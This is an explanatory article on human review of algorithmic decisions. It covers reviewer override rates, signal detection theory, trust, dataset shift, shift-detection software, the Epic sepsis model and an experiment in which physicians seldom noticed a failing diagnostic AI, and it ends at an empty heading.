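# Human oversight of algorithmic decisions: missed malfunctions, overreliance and algorithm aversion

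## What does a person do when overseeing an algorithm's decisions?

In human oversight of algorithmic decisions, software proposes a decision and a person checks it before it takes effect. A hospital may use a program to check head scans for bleeding, for example, and have a radiologist confirm or correct each reading. Banks, courts and social networks use similar checks. People began overseeing automatic equipment in aviation, nuclear power and factories decades ago, and researchers in those fields studied many of the problems that now occur with AI. The European Union's AI Act requires human overseers for high-risk systems.

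Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which someone with that job monitors the system and intervenes when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. The definition includes a developer who tracks a model's behaviour over weeks. Much of the experimental research, however, studies reviewers who accept or reject individual outputs before they take effect.

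On an online forum, for example, a classifier (a program that sorts items into classes) scans every post and flags the ones it scores as hate speech. A moderator reads each flagged post and either accepts the flag, which removes the post, or overrides it, which leaves the post up. An override is a reviewer's rejection of an output in favour of the reviewer's own decision. The job can be hard because some posts are ironic, some refer to events off the platform, and the guidelines are vague and change often.

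Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, use this example in a survey of systems that combine people and machines. They write the reviewer's task as a function, which they call a human oversight policy:

ρ_H : X × Y_M × Z → {accept, reject}

X is the input (here, the post), Y_M is the machine's output (the flag), and Z is the reviewer's own expertise. The policy assigns "accept" or "reject" to every combination of the three. A fuller version adds the model itself as a fourth argument, for reviewers who can examine how it works. Many reviewers can't do this or don't take the model into account, so Punzi and colleagues leave out that argument.

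The main reason to have a person review an algorithm's decisions is Z, the information that the person has and the model lacks. For example, a moderator who knows that a nasty-looking phrase is a joke from last night's football match can catch a false flag that would not be apparent from the text alone. A reviewer who has no such information, and reads the input no better than the model does, is unlikely to improve the decisions.

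Under plain oversight, the machine produces its output first, and the reviewer sees it before deciding. In other designs that Punzi and colleagues describe, a model hands a person the cases it is likely to get wrong, or person and machine correct each other over several rounds. People are slow, so they usually can't check everything. A moderator who sees only flagged posts can clear an innocent one but will never find the hate speech that the classifier missed. A post comes down only if the classifier flags it and the moderator agrees. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) call this rule "diagnostic skepticism" in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*

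### Four outcomes

An output is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or overrides it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | The right decision takes effect | Underreliance: the reviewer throws away a right decision |
| **Output is wrong** | Overreliance: the error takes effect | The reviewer catches the error |

Two rates summarise a reviewer's record. The detection rate, *h*, is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer overrides. The false rejection rate, *f*, is the share of right outputs the reviewer overrides. A low *h* corresponds to overreliance on automation, which Parasuraman and Riley called "misuse" in 1997. A high *f* corresponds to neglect or underuse of automation, which they called "disuse" and said was commonly caused by false alarms.

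The table doesn't show what the reviewer would have decided alone. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags a post and two moderators take it down, one who would have left it up without the flag and one who would have removed it anyway. The table counts both as overreliance, but the flag made only the first moderator's decision worse. Campagner and colleagues therefore record three things for each case (whether the person alone was right, whether the algorithm was right, and whether the final decision was right), which gives eight patterns. They call it "beneficial over-reliance" when a person who was wrong alone follows a right output, although overreliance more commonly refers only to following wrong outputs.

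### What review does to accuracy

For yes/no decisions the two rates are enough to work out how accurate the reviewed system will be. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, the share of its outputs that are right. A final decision can be right because the output was right and the reviewer left it alone, which happens in a share *a*(1 − *f*) of cases. Or the output was wrong and the reviewer overrode it, which happens in a share (1 − *a*)*h*. So:

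accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

If a reviewer overrides 40% of a model's wrong flags and 10% of its correct ones, her effect on accuracy depends on how often the model is right. Given 1,000 flags from a model that is right 90% of the time, she corrects 40 of the 100 wrong flags but overrides 90 of the 900 correct ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. If the model is right only 60% of the time, she corrects 160 of the 400 wrong flags and overrides 60 of the 600 correct ones, so accuracy rises from 60% to 70%.

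Her manager might not notice the damage in the 90% case. She overrode 130 of the 1,000 flags, and 90 of those overrides undid a right decision. But the system was wrong about 100 flags, so 130 overrides looks like a reasonable number. The override rate alone is therefore very weak evidence of whether review is working.

Review helps when the errors caught outnumber the right outputs lost, that is when (1 − *a*)*h* is greater than *af*. Rearranged:

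*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The moderator's ratio *h*/*f* is 4. To improve on the model's decisions, she needs a ratio above the right-hand side, which rises with the model's accuracy, from 1.5 at 60% to 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. She therefore breaks even with a model that is 80% accurate and makes decisions worse when the model is more accurate than that. A reviewer who overrides at random has *h* equal to *f*, a ratio of 1, and improves only models that are wrong more than half the time.

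The formula is simple because it makes three assumptions. The first is that there are only two options, so rejecting a wrong answer automatically produces the right one. A doctor choosing among twenty diagnoses may reject a wrong one and then pick another wrong one. The second is that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If the flags are warnings that a user may harm himself, and dismissing a genuine warning is five times as bad as acting on a false one, the hurdle for a 90% accurate model rises from 9 to 45. The third is that somebody knows which outputs were right. Experimenters know because they choose the cases, but the people running a forum often don't, since moderators disagree about what the guidelines mean.

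In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people sorted images into two categories. The images were either geometric forms, to be sorted by hidden rules, or pictures, to be sorted as real or AI-generated. Participants did the task alone and then, in a later session, with advice they believed came from an AI. The researchers had constructed the advice and made it less accurate for a stretch in the middle of the session. Overall, it was right 79.7% of the time. Participants rejected 54.8% of the wrong advice and 14.5% of the right advice, a ratio of about 3.8. With advice that accurate, the ratio had to exceed about 3.9 for participants to do better than the advice alone. Their final answers were right 79.3% of the time, which was 119 fewer correct answers out of 28,296 than the advice alone would have given.

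*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) describes another experiment, on lie detection. Its 373 participants read accounts of surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines, along with a fictitious classifier's verdict on whether each account was true. About half saw a classifier that was right 89% of the time, and the rest saw one that was right 54% of the time. Their review either worsened the classifier's performance or had no effect on it. Earlier research had found that laypeople tell lies from truth no better than chance, so these reviewers had little expertise to add. The result probably applies more to review by people who lack relevant knowledge than to review in general.

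### Ability and suspicion

A reviewer can catch a larger share of wrong outputs by getting better at spotting them or by rejecting more outputs overall. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed it as a framework for human oversight, with the wrong output as the signal the reviewer must detect.

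The picture behind it goes like this. Every output gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong outputs tend to look worse than right ones, but the two groups overlap, so they form two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the peaks of the curves. The criterion, *c*, is the point past which the reviewer overrides; Langer and colleagues call this side of the matter response bias, the tendency to report an error given some evidence of one. Both follow from the two rates:

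*d*′ = z(*h*) − z(*f*)

*c* = −½[z(*h*) + z(*f*)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. For the moderator with *h* = 0.4 and *f* = 0.1, *d*′ is −0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.03, and *c* is about 0.77. A high *c* means an output has to look quite bad before she overrides it.

Suppose her manager now complains that she lets too many false flags through. She becomes more suspicious and catches 70% of wrong outputs. If she is no better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, *d*′ stays at 1.03, her false rejection rate has to rise to about 31%, and her criterion drops to about zero.

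| Model's accuracy | After sparing review (*h* = 0.4, *f* = 0.1) | After suspicious review (*h* = 0.7, *f* ≈ 0.31) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 70% |
| 60% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% | 69% |
| 90% | 85% | 69% |

Her new suspicion improves the results when the model is right half the time. It makes them much worse when the model is right 90% of the time, even though her detection rate improves. The right-hand column hardly changes because a reviewer with these rates does about as well as a person who ignores the algorithm and is right 70% of the time.

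On the standard assumption that the two curves are normal and equally wide, a reviewer of the 90% model with a *d*′ of 1.03 and the best possible criterion would override about 5% of wrong outputs and 0.4% of right ones. That yields an accuracy of about 90.2%. So a reviewer of modest ability can add almost nothing to a good model's accuracy, and she gets even that small gain only by leaving nearly all its outputs alone. A large improvement requires a larger *d*′, which means better information or more skill.

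Urging people to be careful doesn't clearly help them judge an algorithm's advice. Peters and Scharlau told some participants to stay sceptical and decide for themselves when to use the advice. This group rejected 55.8% of wrong advice and 14.9% of right advice, compared with 54.0% and 14.1% among people given neutral instructions. These differences are tiny and may be due to chance, and the sceptical group did not perform better.

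An audit by Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Accuracy*, contains an extreme case of a moving criterion. The overseers were five language models, so it doesn't show how human reviewers behave. Each model accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations, with evidence of any error always in view. The researchers varied how much detail each recommendation included about the checks supposedly behind it. Detection stayed above 99% across the five models throughout, but in the most susceptible one, the false rejection rate rose from 58% to 96% as the detail increased. That model's detection rate, which stayed close to perfect, would not have revealed this change on its own.

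The criterion can also shift in people without any visible change in accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone. Others saw a recommendation that was right 70% of the time, in some versions with an explanation or tools for exploring alternatives. The signal here was the theme rather than an error by the AI, so a lower criterion meant people were more ready to say that the theme was present. All three groups that saw recommendations had a lower criterion than the people working alone, by between 0.19 and 0.34. A group that could explore the evidence but got no recommendation showed no significant shift. Accuracy and *d*′ did not differ significantly between the groups. Each person solved only 20 puzzles, so this is early evidence. If the result holds up, a recommendation can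 change which mistakes people make without changing their overall accuracy, which matters wherever a false accusation does more harm than a miss.

Langer and colleagues want to apply the theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. To count detections of unfairness, researchers must also choose a standard of fairness, and two reviewers with different standards will disagree about which outputs were errors.

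### Two standards of success

Whether review "works" depends on the comparison. One standard is that the reviewed system should beat the algorithm alone. The other is that it should not fall below the unassisted baseline, meaning how well the same people decide without seeing the algorithm's output. Campagner and colleagues write stricter versions of both as inequalities, where F is the final decision, A the algorithm's, H the person's and X the truth:

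Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X)

Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X)

When a person and an algorithm do better together than either does alone, some researchers call it synergy and others call it complementary performance.

The experiment by Peters and Scharlau shows how much results can differ between the two standards. Their published counts imply that participants were right about 66% of the time on their own. With advice they were right 79.3% of the time, and the advice alone was right 79.7% of the time. Participants were therefore much more accurate with advice than without it, but an organisation deciding whether to use reviewers would find that they added no accuracy to the advice.

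Which standard applies depends on what would happen otherwise. If a forum would let the classifier remove posts by itself, the reviewers have to outperform the classifier. If it would go back to moderators reading posts without flags, the fair comparison is with their unassisted performance. Campagner and colleagues also cite a proof that no fixed rule for combining the two judgements can generally achieve synergy if it uses only each party's overall accuracy. The moderator therefore has to work out case by case which of the classifier's outputs are wrong, even if she knows that it is right more often than she is.

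Neither standard covers everything that people want from oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers oversight effective when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", which includes preventing harm, promoting fairness and making decisions more accountable. Gaube and colleagues rank the aims of oversight by how demanding they are. The least demanding is for a person to take over when the system fails or reaches its limits, the next is to detect errors, and the most demanding is synergy. A reviewer who slightly reduces accuracy on ordinary days could still be worth having for rare, terrible failures, but someone would have to show that she catches them.

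### Trust and reliance

Reliance refers to whether a reviewer follows a system's output, and trust to what the reviewer believes or feels about how reliable the system is. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treated trust as one of the attitudes that may lie behind misuse and disuse, which makes it a possible cause of reliance. A moderator with 400 posts left in the queue may accept flags from a classifier she doesn't trust. Another may trust the classifier but still override a flag because she recognises that the post is a joke.

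Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is, both overall and on the case at hand. The second is harder, because a moderator who correctly believes that 90% of flags are right still doesn't know which 10% to reject. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction for reliance, which it defines as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation. It separately measures the loss from following recommendations too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to distinguish one case from another.

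Many researchers ask people how much they trust a system, which is easier than counting overrides, but the answers predict behaviour only weakly. Peters and Scharlau asked for trust ratings throughout the session with advice and found a correlation of 0.37 between a person's average trust and the share of advice they accepted, which leaves roughly 86% of the variation in acceptance unexplained. People who reported more trust also improved more when the advice was right and worsened more when it was wrong.

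## How does dataset shift make a model fail without warning?

A model's accuracy depends on the data it receives as well as on its software, so trust that matches its reliability this year may not match it next year. A hate-speech classifier that is right about 90% of this year's posts can do much worse on next year's, even if no one changes the code. A common cause is dataset shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives. After a shift, the software still produces an output for every case, in the same format as before. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) call these breakdowns "silent failures" in *dashi*, a paper about software for studying shift in health records.

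### Three kinds of shift

Let X be the input and Y the true outcome, for example a chest X-ray and whether the patient has pneumonia. The joint distribution P(X, Y) describes how often each combination of the two occurs. There are two ways to break it into parts:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

P(X) is how common each kind of X-ray is, and P(Y | X) is the chance of pneumonia given a particular X-ray. P(Y) is the share of patients who have pneumonia, or its prevalence. P(X | Y) describes what the X-rays of patients with and without pneumonia look like. The kind of shift depends on which of these changes.

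In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the link between inputs and outcomes, P(Y | X), stays the same. New equipment is a common cause. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for diagnosing eye disease that worked well on scans from one machine but not on scans from another, so its developers had to standardise the scans first. A model can fail even when the link hasn't changed, because it learned that link only from the inputs in its training data, and what it learned may be wrong for unfamiliar inputs.

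In label shift, also called prevalence shift, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, pneumonia might be more common in winter than in summer, while a pneumonia X-ray looks the same all year. Challen and colleagues also cite a study in which a model that predicted acute kidney injury produced more false alarms as the condition became rarer over the years.

In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, often because people start behaving differently. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (2026) gives the example of doctors adopting a new treatment guideline. Patients whose test results used to predict a bad outcome may then recover. On a forum, users may turn a harmless phrase into a slur, so a moderator should then take down posts that she would have been right to leave up a year earlier.

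Real events often mix all three, and the damage varies a lot. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a model built on intensive-care records from 2008–2010 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Per 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case in 2017–2019 than in 2008–2010 and raised seven more false alarms. This decline is fairly mild for a model almost a decade old, but it was measured on old records, not on a ward where doctors were using the model. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review, cites work by Vela and colleagues in which performance got worse in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. The review cautions that this isn't an estimate of how many tools in use will degrade.

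### How the same alarm comes to mean something else

Label shift can make a model's alarms much less reliable even if the model classifies sick and healthy patients as well as before. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90% (it raises an alarm for 90% of sick patients) and a specificity of 90% (it raises no alarm for 90% of healthy ones). A hospital first uses it on a ward where 20% of patients have the disease, then on one where 2% do.

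| Per 1,000 patients | 20% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 69% | 16% |

With sensitivity *s*, specificity *q* and prevalence *p*, the general formula is:

share of correct alarms = *sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)]

An alarm looks the same on screen in both wards and carries the same evidence, since it is nine times as likely for a sick patient as for a healthy one. That evidence raises the odds of disease from 1:4 to 9:4 on the first ward, and from 1:49 to 9:49 on the second. A doctor who looks only at the patient in front of her can't see that the second ward has far more healthy patients for each sick one. If she accepts alarms as readily as she did on the first ward, she will treat more than five healthy patients for each sick one, instead of fewer than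 one for every two.

The test's accuracy would not reveal the problem either, because it is 90% on both wards. The number of alarms falls from 260 to 116 per 1,000 patients, but people are less likely to complain about a drop in alarms than about a rise.

The change also affects how a reviewer should use her overrides, even though her screen looks the same. If she sees only the alarms, the share of right outputs, *a*, drops from 0.69 to 0.16. To improve on the alarms, her ratio of detection rate to false rejection rate must exceed *a*/(1 − *a*), which falls from 2.25 to about 0.18. She could then raise the share of right decisions by overriding every alarm, but she would dismiss all 18 sick patients whom the test had found.

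### Failures inside a subgroup

An overall accuracy figure can hide a failure that affects only some of the cases. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time for everyone, and then one clinic, which supplies 5% of the patients, buys a new scanner. Accuracy for that clinic's patients falls to 60%. Overall accuracy becomes:

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 60% = 88.5%

A drop of 1.5 points looks like ordinary variation, but the model now makes four times as many errors on the clinic's patients. If it improved by about 1.6 points for everybody else, the overall figure would not change.

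To find the failure, someone has to guess that the clinic matters and calculate the model's accuracy there separately. A hospital can split its results by clinic, age, sex or scanner, but each group then contains fewer cases, which makes its accuracy figure noisier.

### Why single cases reveal so little

Even a large overall decline is hard to recognise from individual cases. A model that is right 90% of the time makes mistakes, and so does one that is right 80% of the time, so a single wrong output is weak evidence about which one a reviewer is dealing with. She needs a count of right and wrong outputs, and statisticians have a standard approximation for how many:

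*n* = { [1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))] / (*p*₀ − *p*₁) }²

Here *p*₀ is the old accuracy and *p*₁ the new one. The constant 1.645 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% in a one-sided test, which checks only for a decline. The constant 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real decline. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the numerator is about 0.83. Dividing it by 0.1 and squaring the result gives about 70 cases.

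The formula requires about 2,600 cases to detect the drop from 90% to 88.5%. If the affected clinic's cases were counted separately, about a dozen would be enough.

A busy radiologist could get through seventy cases in a day or two, but the formula counts only cases with known outcomes. A cancer that a model missed may take years to be discovered. A bank that turns down a loan applicant never learns whether he would have repaid. When a moderator takes down a post, no later event reveals whether the classifier was right to flag it. The decision can also change the outcome. In a hypothetical case from Challen and colleagues, a model gives certain cancer patients a poor prognosis, so they receive palliative rather than curative treatment, and their deaths seem to confirm the prediction.

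In the example with two prevalences, a doctor who learned whether each alarm was correct would need only about five alarms to tell a 69% rate of correct alarms from a 16% one. Without that information, the doctor might not be able to tell the two rates apart even after five thousand alarms.

A single reviewer also gathers evidence more slowly than the whole department, at a tenth of the rate if ten radiologists share the work. Few reviewers keep a tally, so most compare this month's cases with a vague memory of earlier ones. A reviewer who did keep a tally and ran a new test on it every week at the 5% significance level would raise two or three false alarms a year even if nothing had changed.

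Many hospitals don't have a good system for pooling this evidence either. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026), monitoring of radiology AI frequently relies on informal user feedback, occasional audits of old cases and reports of harm, and often needs known outcomes.

### How software detects a shift

Software can compare thousands of cases at once, and it doesn't have to wait for outcomes if it compares only the inputs. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many ways of doing this with image classifiers. The approach that did best overall works like this:

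1. Take a reference sample of familiar cases and a batch of new ones.
2. Run the classifier on both. An image contains hundreds or thousands of pixel values, but a classifier with ten categories reduces it to ten probabilities, one per category.
3. For each category, compare the distribution of the probabilities in the two samples. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this by drawing a cumulative curve for each sample and measuring the largest gap between the curves.
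4. Report a shift if any of the ten gaps is too large to put down to chance. Ten tests offer ten opportunities for a false alarm, so each has to pass a threshold of 0.5% instead of 5%.

Statisticians call this a two-sample test on a reduced representation. Rabanser and colleagues tried it on two sets of small images, which they altered with noise, rotations, missing categories and other changes. With 100 new images, the method detected 47% of the shifts overall, including 82% of the large shifts and 14% of the small ones. With 10,000 images, it detected 79% overall.

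The researchers also simulated label shift by removing images of one category. The test detected this only 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% of the time with 10,000. When a shift affected a tenth of the images, the test detected it 25% and 66% of the time at those sample sizes. So a test of the inputs may also miss the subgroup failures that an accuracy figure does not show.

The test can also detect harmless shifts. It found one between the official training and test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, apparently because the sixes in the training images leaned slightly to the right. The shift did not hurt the classifier's performance. To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggest having someone label the new cases that look least like the old ones, then checking the model's answers on those cases. This requires far fewer labels than checking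 the whole batch.

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) aims to find harmful shifts from fewer cases and without labels. Its test, the Detectron, trains a second classifier to do well on the old data while disagreeing with the original model on the new batch. Doing well on the old data takes priority. With a batch of 20, each disagreement counts 1/21 as much as a right answer on an old case, so even 20 disagreements would not make up for getting one old case wrong.

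The less the new cases resemble the old ones, the less the old data constrain the second classifier's answers, and the more often it can contradict the original model. The program trains up to five such classifiers in turn, each on the cases where the earlier ones still agreed with the model, and records the share of the batch on which any of them disagreed with it. It does the same with 100 batches of familiar cases and reports a shift if the new batch produces more disagreement than about 95 of them.

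The researchers applied the Detectron to three real differences between datasets and compared it with a test on the model's output probabilities like the one in *Failing Loudly*.

| Source of the new cases | Detectron, 10 cases | Detectron, 50 cases | Output test, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs gathered again in a slightly different way | 37% | 83% | 12% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 97% | 96% | 87% |
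| Heart patients from other health systems | 24% | 82% | 46% |

These detection rates are for shifts known to reduce accuracy, with false alarms held to 5%, and they are impressive for such small batches. The comparison with familiar batches can take a lot of computing time because it can involve training up to 500 classifiers, but an organisation can do that part before it starts using the model. The Detectron may also miss harmful shifts when many different models fit the training data equally well. Ginsberg and colleagues stress that it tests only for covariate shift.

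A hospital that detects a change in its data needs to know what kind of change it is before choosing a fix. A simple adjustment to the model's probabilities can be enough if only the prevalence has changed, but it can make things worse if the hospital has changed scanners. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for telling these two kinds of change apart.

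Their program compares new images with reference images, using both the model's outputs and a numerical summary of each image from a separate network trained without labels. If it finds a difference, it estimates the new prevalence from the outputs and resamples the reference images to match. If the two sets then look alike, it attributes the shift to prevalence. If they still differ, it infers some covariate shift and compares the outputs again to check whether prevalence has changed as well. With 500 images, the program correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts and 89% of shifts caused by different scanners or image sources. It needed 1,000 images to identify 85% of shifts that combined the two.

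The same experiments revealed a weakness in tests that use only the model's outputs. When Roschewitz and colleagues changed the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients, such a test detected the change less than 5% of the time. A test that used the image summaries detected it much more often. A change that doesn't affect the outputs may be harmless, but a hospital would presumably want to know that its mix of patients had changed.

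Ginsberg and colleagues write that covariate shift is the only kind of dataset shift anyone can identify without known outcomes. This is consistent with the results on prevalence, because a change in prevalence also changes the mix of inputs. Software can estimate the new prevalence from the new mix, but only by assuming that sick and healthy patients each look the same as they did before. If that assumption is false, the estimate may be wrong, and the unlabelled data may not reveal the error.

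Concept shift is worse, because it may leave no trace in a model's inputs or outputs. If the phrase that became a slur appears just as often as before, in posts that otherwise read the same, the classifier's inputs haven't changed, so neither have its outputs. Every test computed from them will give the same result as last year, whether it uses a hundred posts or ten million. In practice, a change in meaning often comes with some change in the posts, and a test might detect that side effect, but it would not be detecting the change in meaning itself.

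Newer tools haven't removed this limit. The 2026 software from Fernández-Narro and colleagues measures how much data differ between months or hospitals, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and maps the results. It can also train a model on each month's data and test it on every other month's, which can reveal a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. But this test requires the outcomes. It also uses the software's own models, so a poor result is a warning about the data, not a direct measurement of the model a hospital uses.

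The obvious remedy is to find out the true outcome in some cases. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that radiologists could read a random selection of the X-rays that an AI system has classed as normal. A random sample can reveal any kind of shift, including ones nobody thought of, but it may need to be large when errors are rare. By the formula above, radiologists would have to read about 800 X-rays to notice that the share of missed disease among "normal" X-rays had doubled from 1% to 2%.

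### Sepsis alarms in American hospitals

The best-documented deployment is probably the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems, a maker of hospital software, released in 2018. Hundreds of American hospitals used it to warn staff about patients who might be developing sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. The paper's summary gives an area under the curve of 0.63, substantially worse than the developer had reported. This figure is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 would be no better than guessing. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* (2026) cites the same study as finding that the model detected 33% of sepsis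 cases and that 12% of its alarms were correct.

It isn't clear how much of this was due to dataset shift. In a later paper, some of the same researchers attribute it to the model's limited ability to generalise, but also to its use of antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a model that relies on those orders can appear accurate in development while giving the doctor little new information. This design fault would do damage even if the data never changed.

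The data changed more clearly during the pandemic. The University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first hospitalised Covid-19 patient, because nurses reported too many alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives this as an example of dataset shift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) then compared alerts at Michigan and three other health systems in the three weeks before and after each hospital's first Covid-19 case. The number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634 while daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

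The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so those numbers don't show that the model became less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain why a larger share of them set off alerts. Even correct alerts might have been of little use, since many hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis. Still, staff faced 43% more alerts with a third fewer patients. Nurses raised the problem after noticing the volume of alerts. A shift that made alerts rarer, or less accurate without changing their number, would not have given them this clue.

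Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. It outperformed the original at all four, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

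When the researchers set the alarm to catch 60% of sepsis cases at each site, the share of flagged patients who developed sepsis ranged from 13% to 26%. Sepsis was much more common at Michigan (5.9% of encounters) than at MetroHealth in Cleveland (2.2%), yet 13% of flagged patients at Michigan had it, compared with 20% at MetroHealth, because the model falsely flagged a much larger share of Michigan's patients without sepsis. Prevalence therefore doesn't explain the pattern. The researchers suggest that cases are harder to predict when they begin later in a hospital stay, among patients with more complicated illnesses. All four sites had tuned the model beforehand, so shift alone can't explain the differences.

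The study also shows how hard it is to establish outcomes. Its definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis both the model and the doctors missed would not count as a miss. An alert could also prompt a doctor to place those orders, which would make the alert look correct. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the new version arrived, which makes a large distortion of this sort less likely.

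Both versions give each patient a score from 0 to 100. To catch 60% of cases with the new version, Michigan would have to set the alarm at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Atlanta, at 37. A doctor who moved from Emory to Michigan and kept treating scores below 37 as reassuring would miss at least 40% of the patients about to develop sepsis, and probably many more.

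## Do reviewers notice when a model starts to fail?

Unlike tests on a model's inputs, a reviewer can judge each case herself and see whether she agrees with the model. If the model gets worse, she should disagree with it more often, even if nobody tells her who was right. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice a failure under these conditions in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Most participants didn't report a failure, although by the end the AI was wrong about every case.

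### Heart sounds and a failing AI

The 48 participants, described in the paper as physicians, were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in training and 11 more experienced doctors. Between October 2023 and May 2024, each listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds, looked at two graphs of each sound, and classified it as normal or abnormal. Each recording came with an AI recommendation. The researchers had edited the recommendations by hand to control how many were wrong, so the results don't depend on how good AI was in 2023. They told participants that the system had reached 96% accuracy in validation, a figure they took from published research.

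The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The AI was correct on 90% of the first block, 60% of the second, 50% of the third and none of the fourth. In the fourth block, the researchers paired each sound with graphs of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The accuracy of their first answers, which serve as the unassisted baseline, did not differ significantly between blocks, so the recordings don't seem to have become harder.

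Participants' final answers were right 81% of the time in the first block and 58% in the last. In the first block they gave about 41 fewer right answers than the AI, out of 480. In the other three blocks they did better than the AI but worse than the unassisted baseline, so they would have done better without the recommendations.

The last block is the easiest to interpret because every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers. Participants were right exactly when they overrode the AI, so the 58% accuracy is also the override rate and the detection rate. They accepted the other 42% of the recommendations (200 out of 480), compared with about 240 if they had tossed a coin each time.

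Participants may have reviewed the AI's recommendations in the same way throughout, even though their accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Suppose they always overrode 58% of wrong recommendations and 16% of right ones. The formula for accuracy after review then gives 81% with an AI that is right 90% of the time and 58% with one that is always wrong. People who had noticed the failure should have become more willing to override the AI, but these two figures don't show that they did. The comparison is less reliable because the mismatched graphs could have affected how people judged the last block.

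When the researchers interviewed participants after the session, only six of the 48 (12.5%) volunteered that the system had become less reliable. When asked explicitly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said so. The second figure may overstate how many had noticed, because asking about changes suggests that there were some. Even after the system had been wrong ten times in a row, average trust had fallen only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale on which 3 is neutral.

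Deciding before seeing the recommendation is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an output. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help people catch errors, as some earlier work had suggested. But in the last block, people who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Over the whole session, the groups did not differ significantly. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the last block nearly one time in ten. The experiment therefore gives no sign that deciding first helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

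It is still odd that people who had first answered on their own did so badly. In the last block, the AI contradicted every right first answer and confirmed every wrong one, so participants who started out wrong had no reason to reconsider, and those who started out right had to reject its recommendation to stay right. The group's final accuracy was lower than its first-answer accuracy, so some people gave up right answers after seeing a wrong recommendation.

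### Why a doctor might doubt herself

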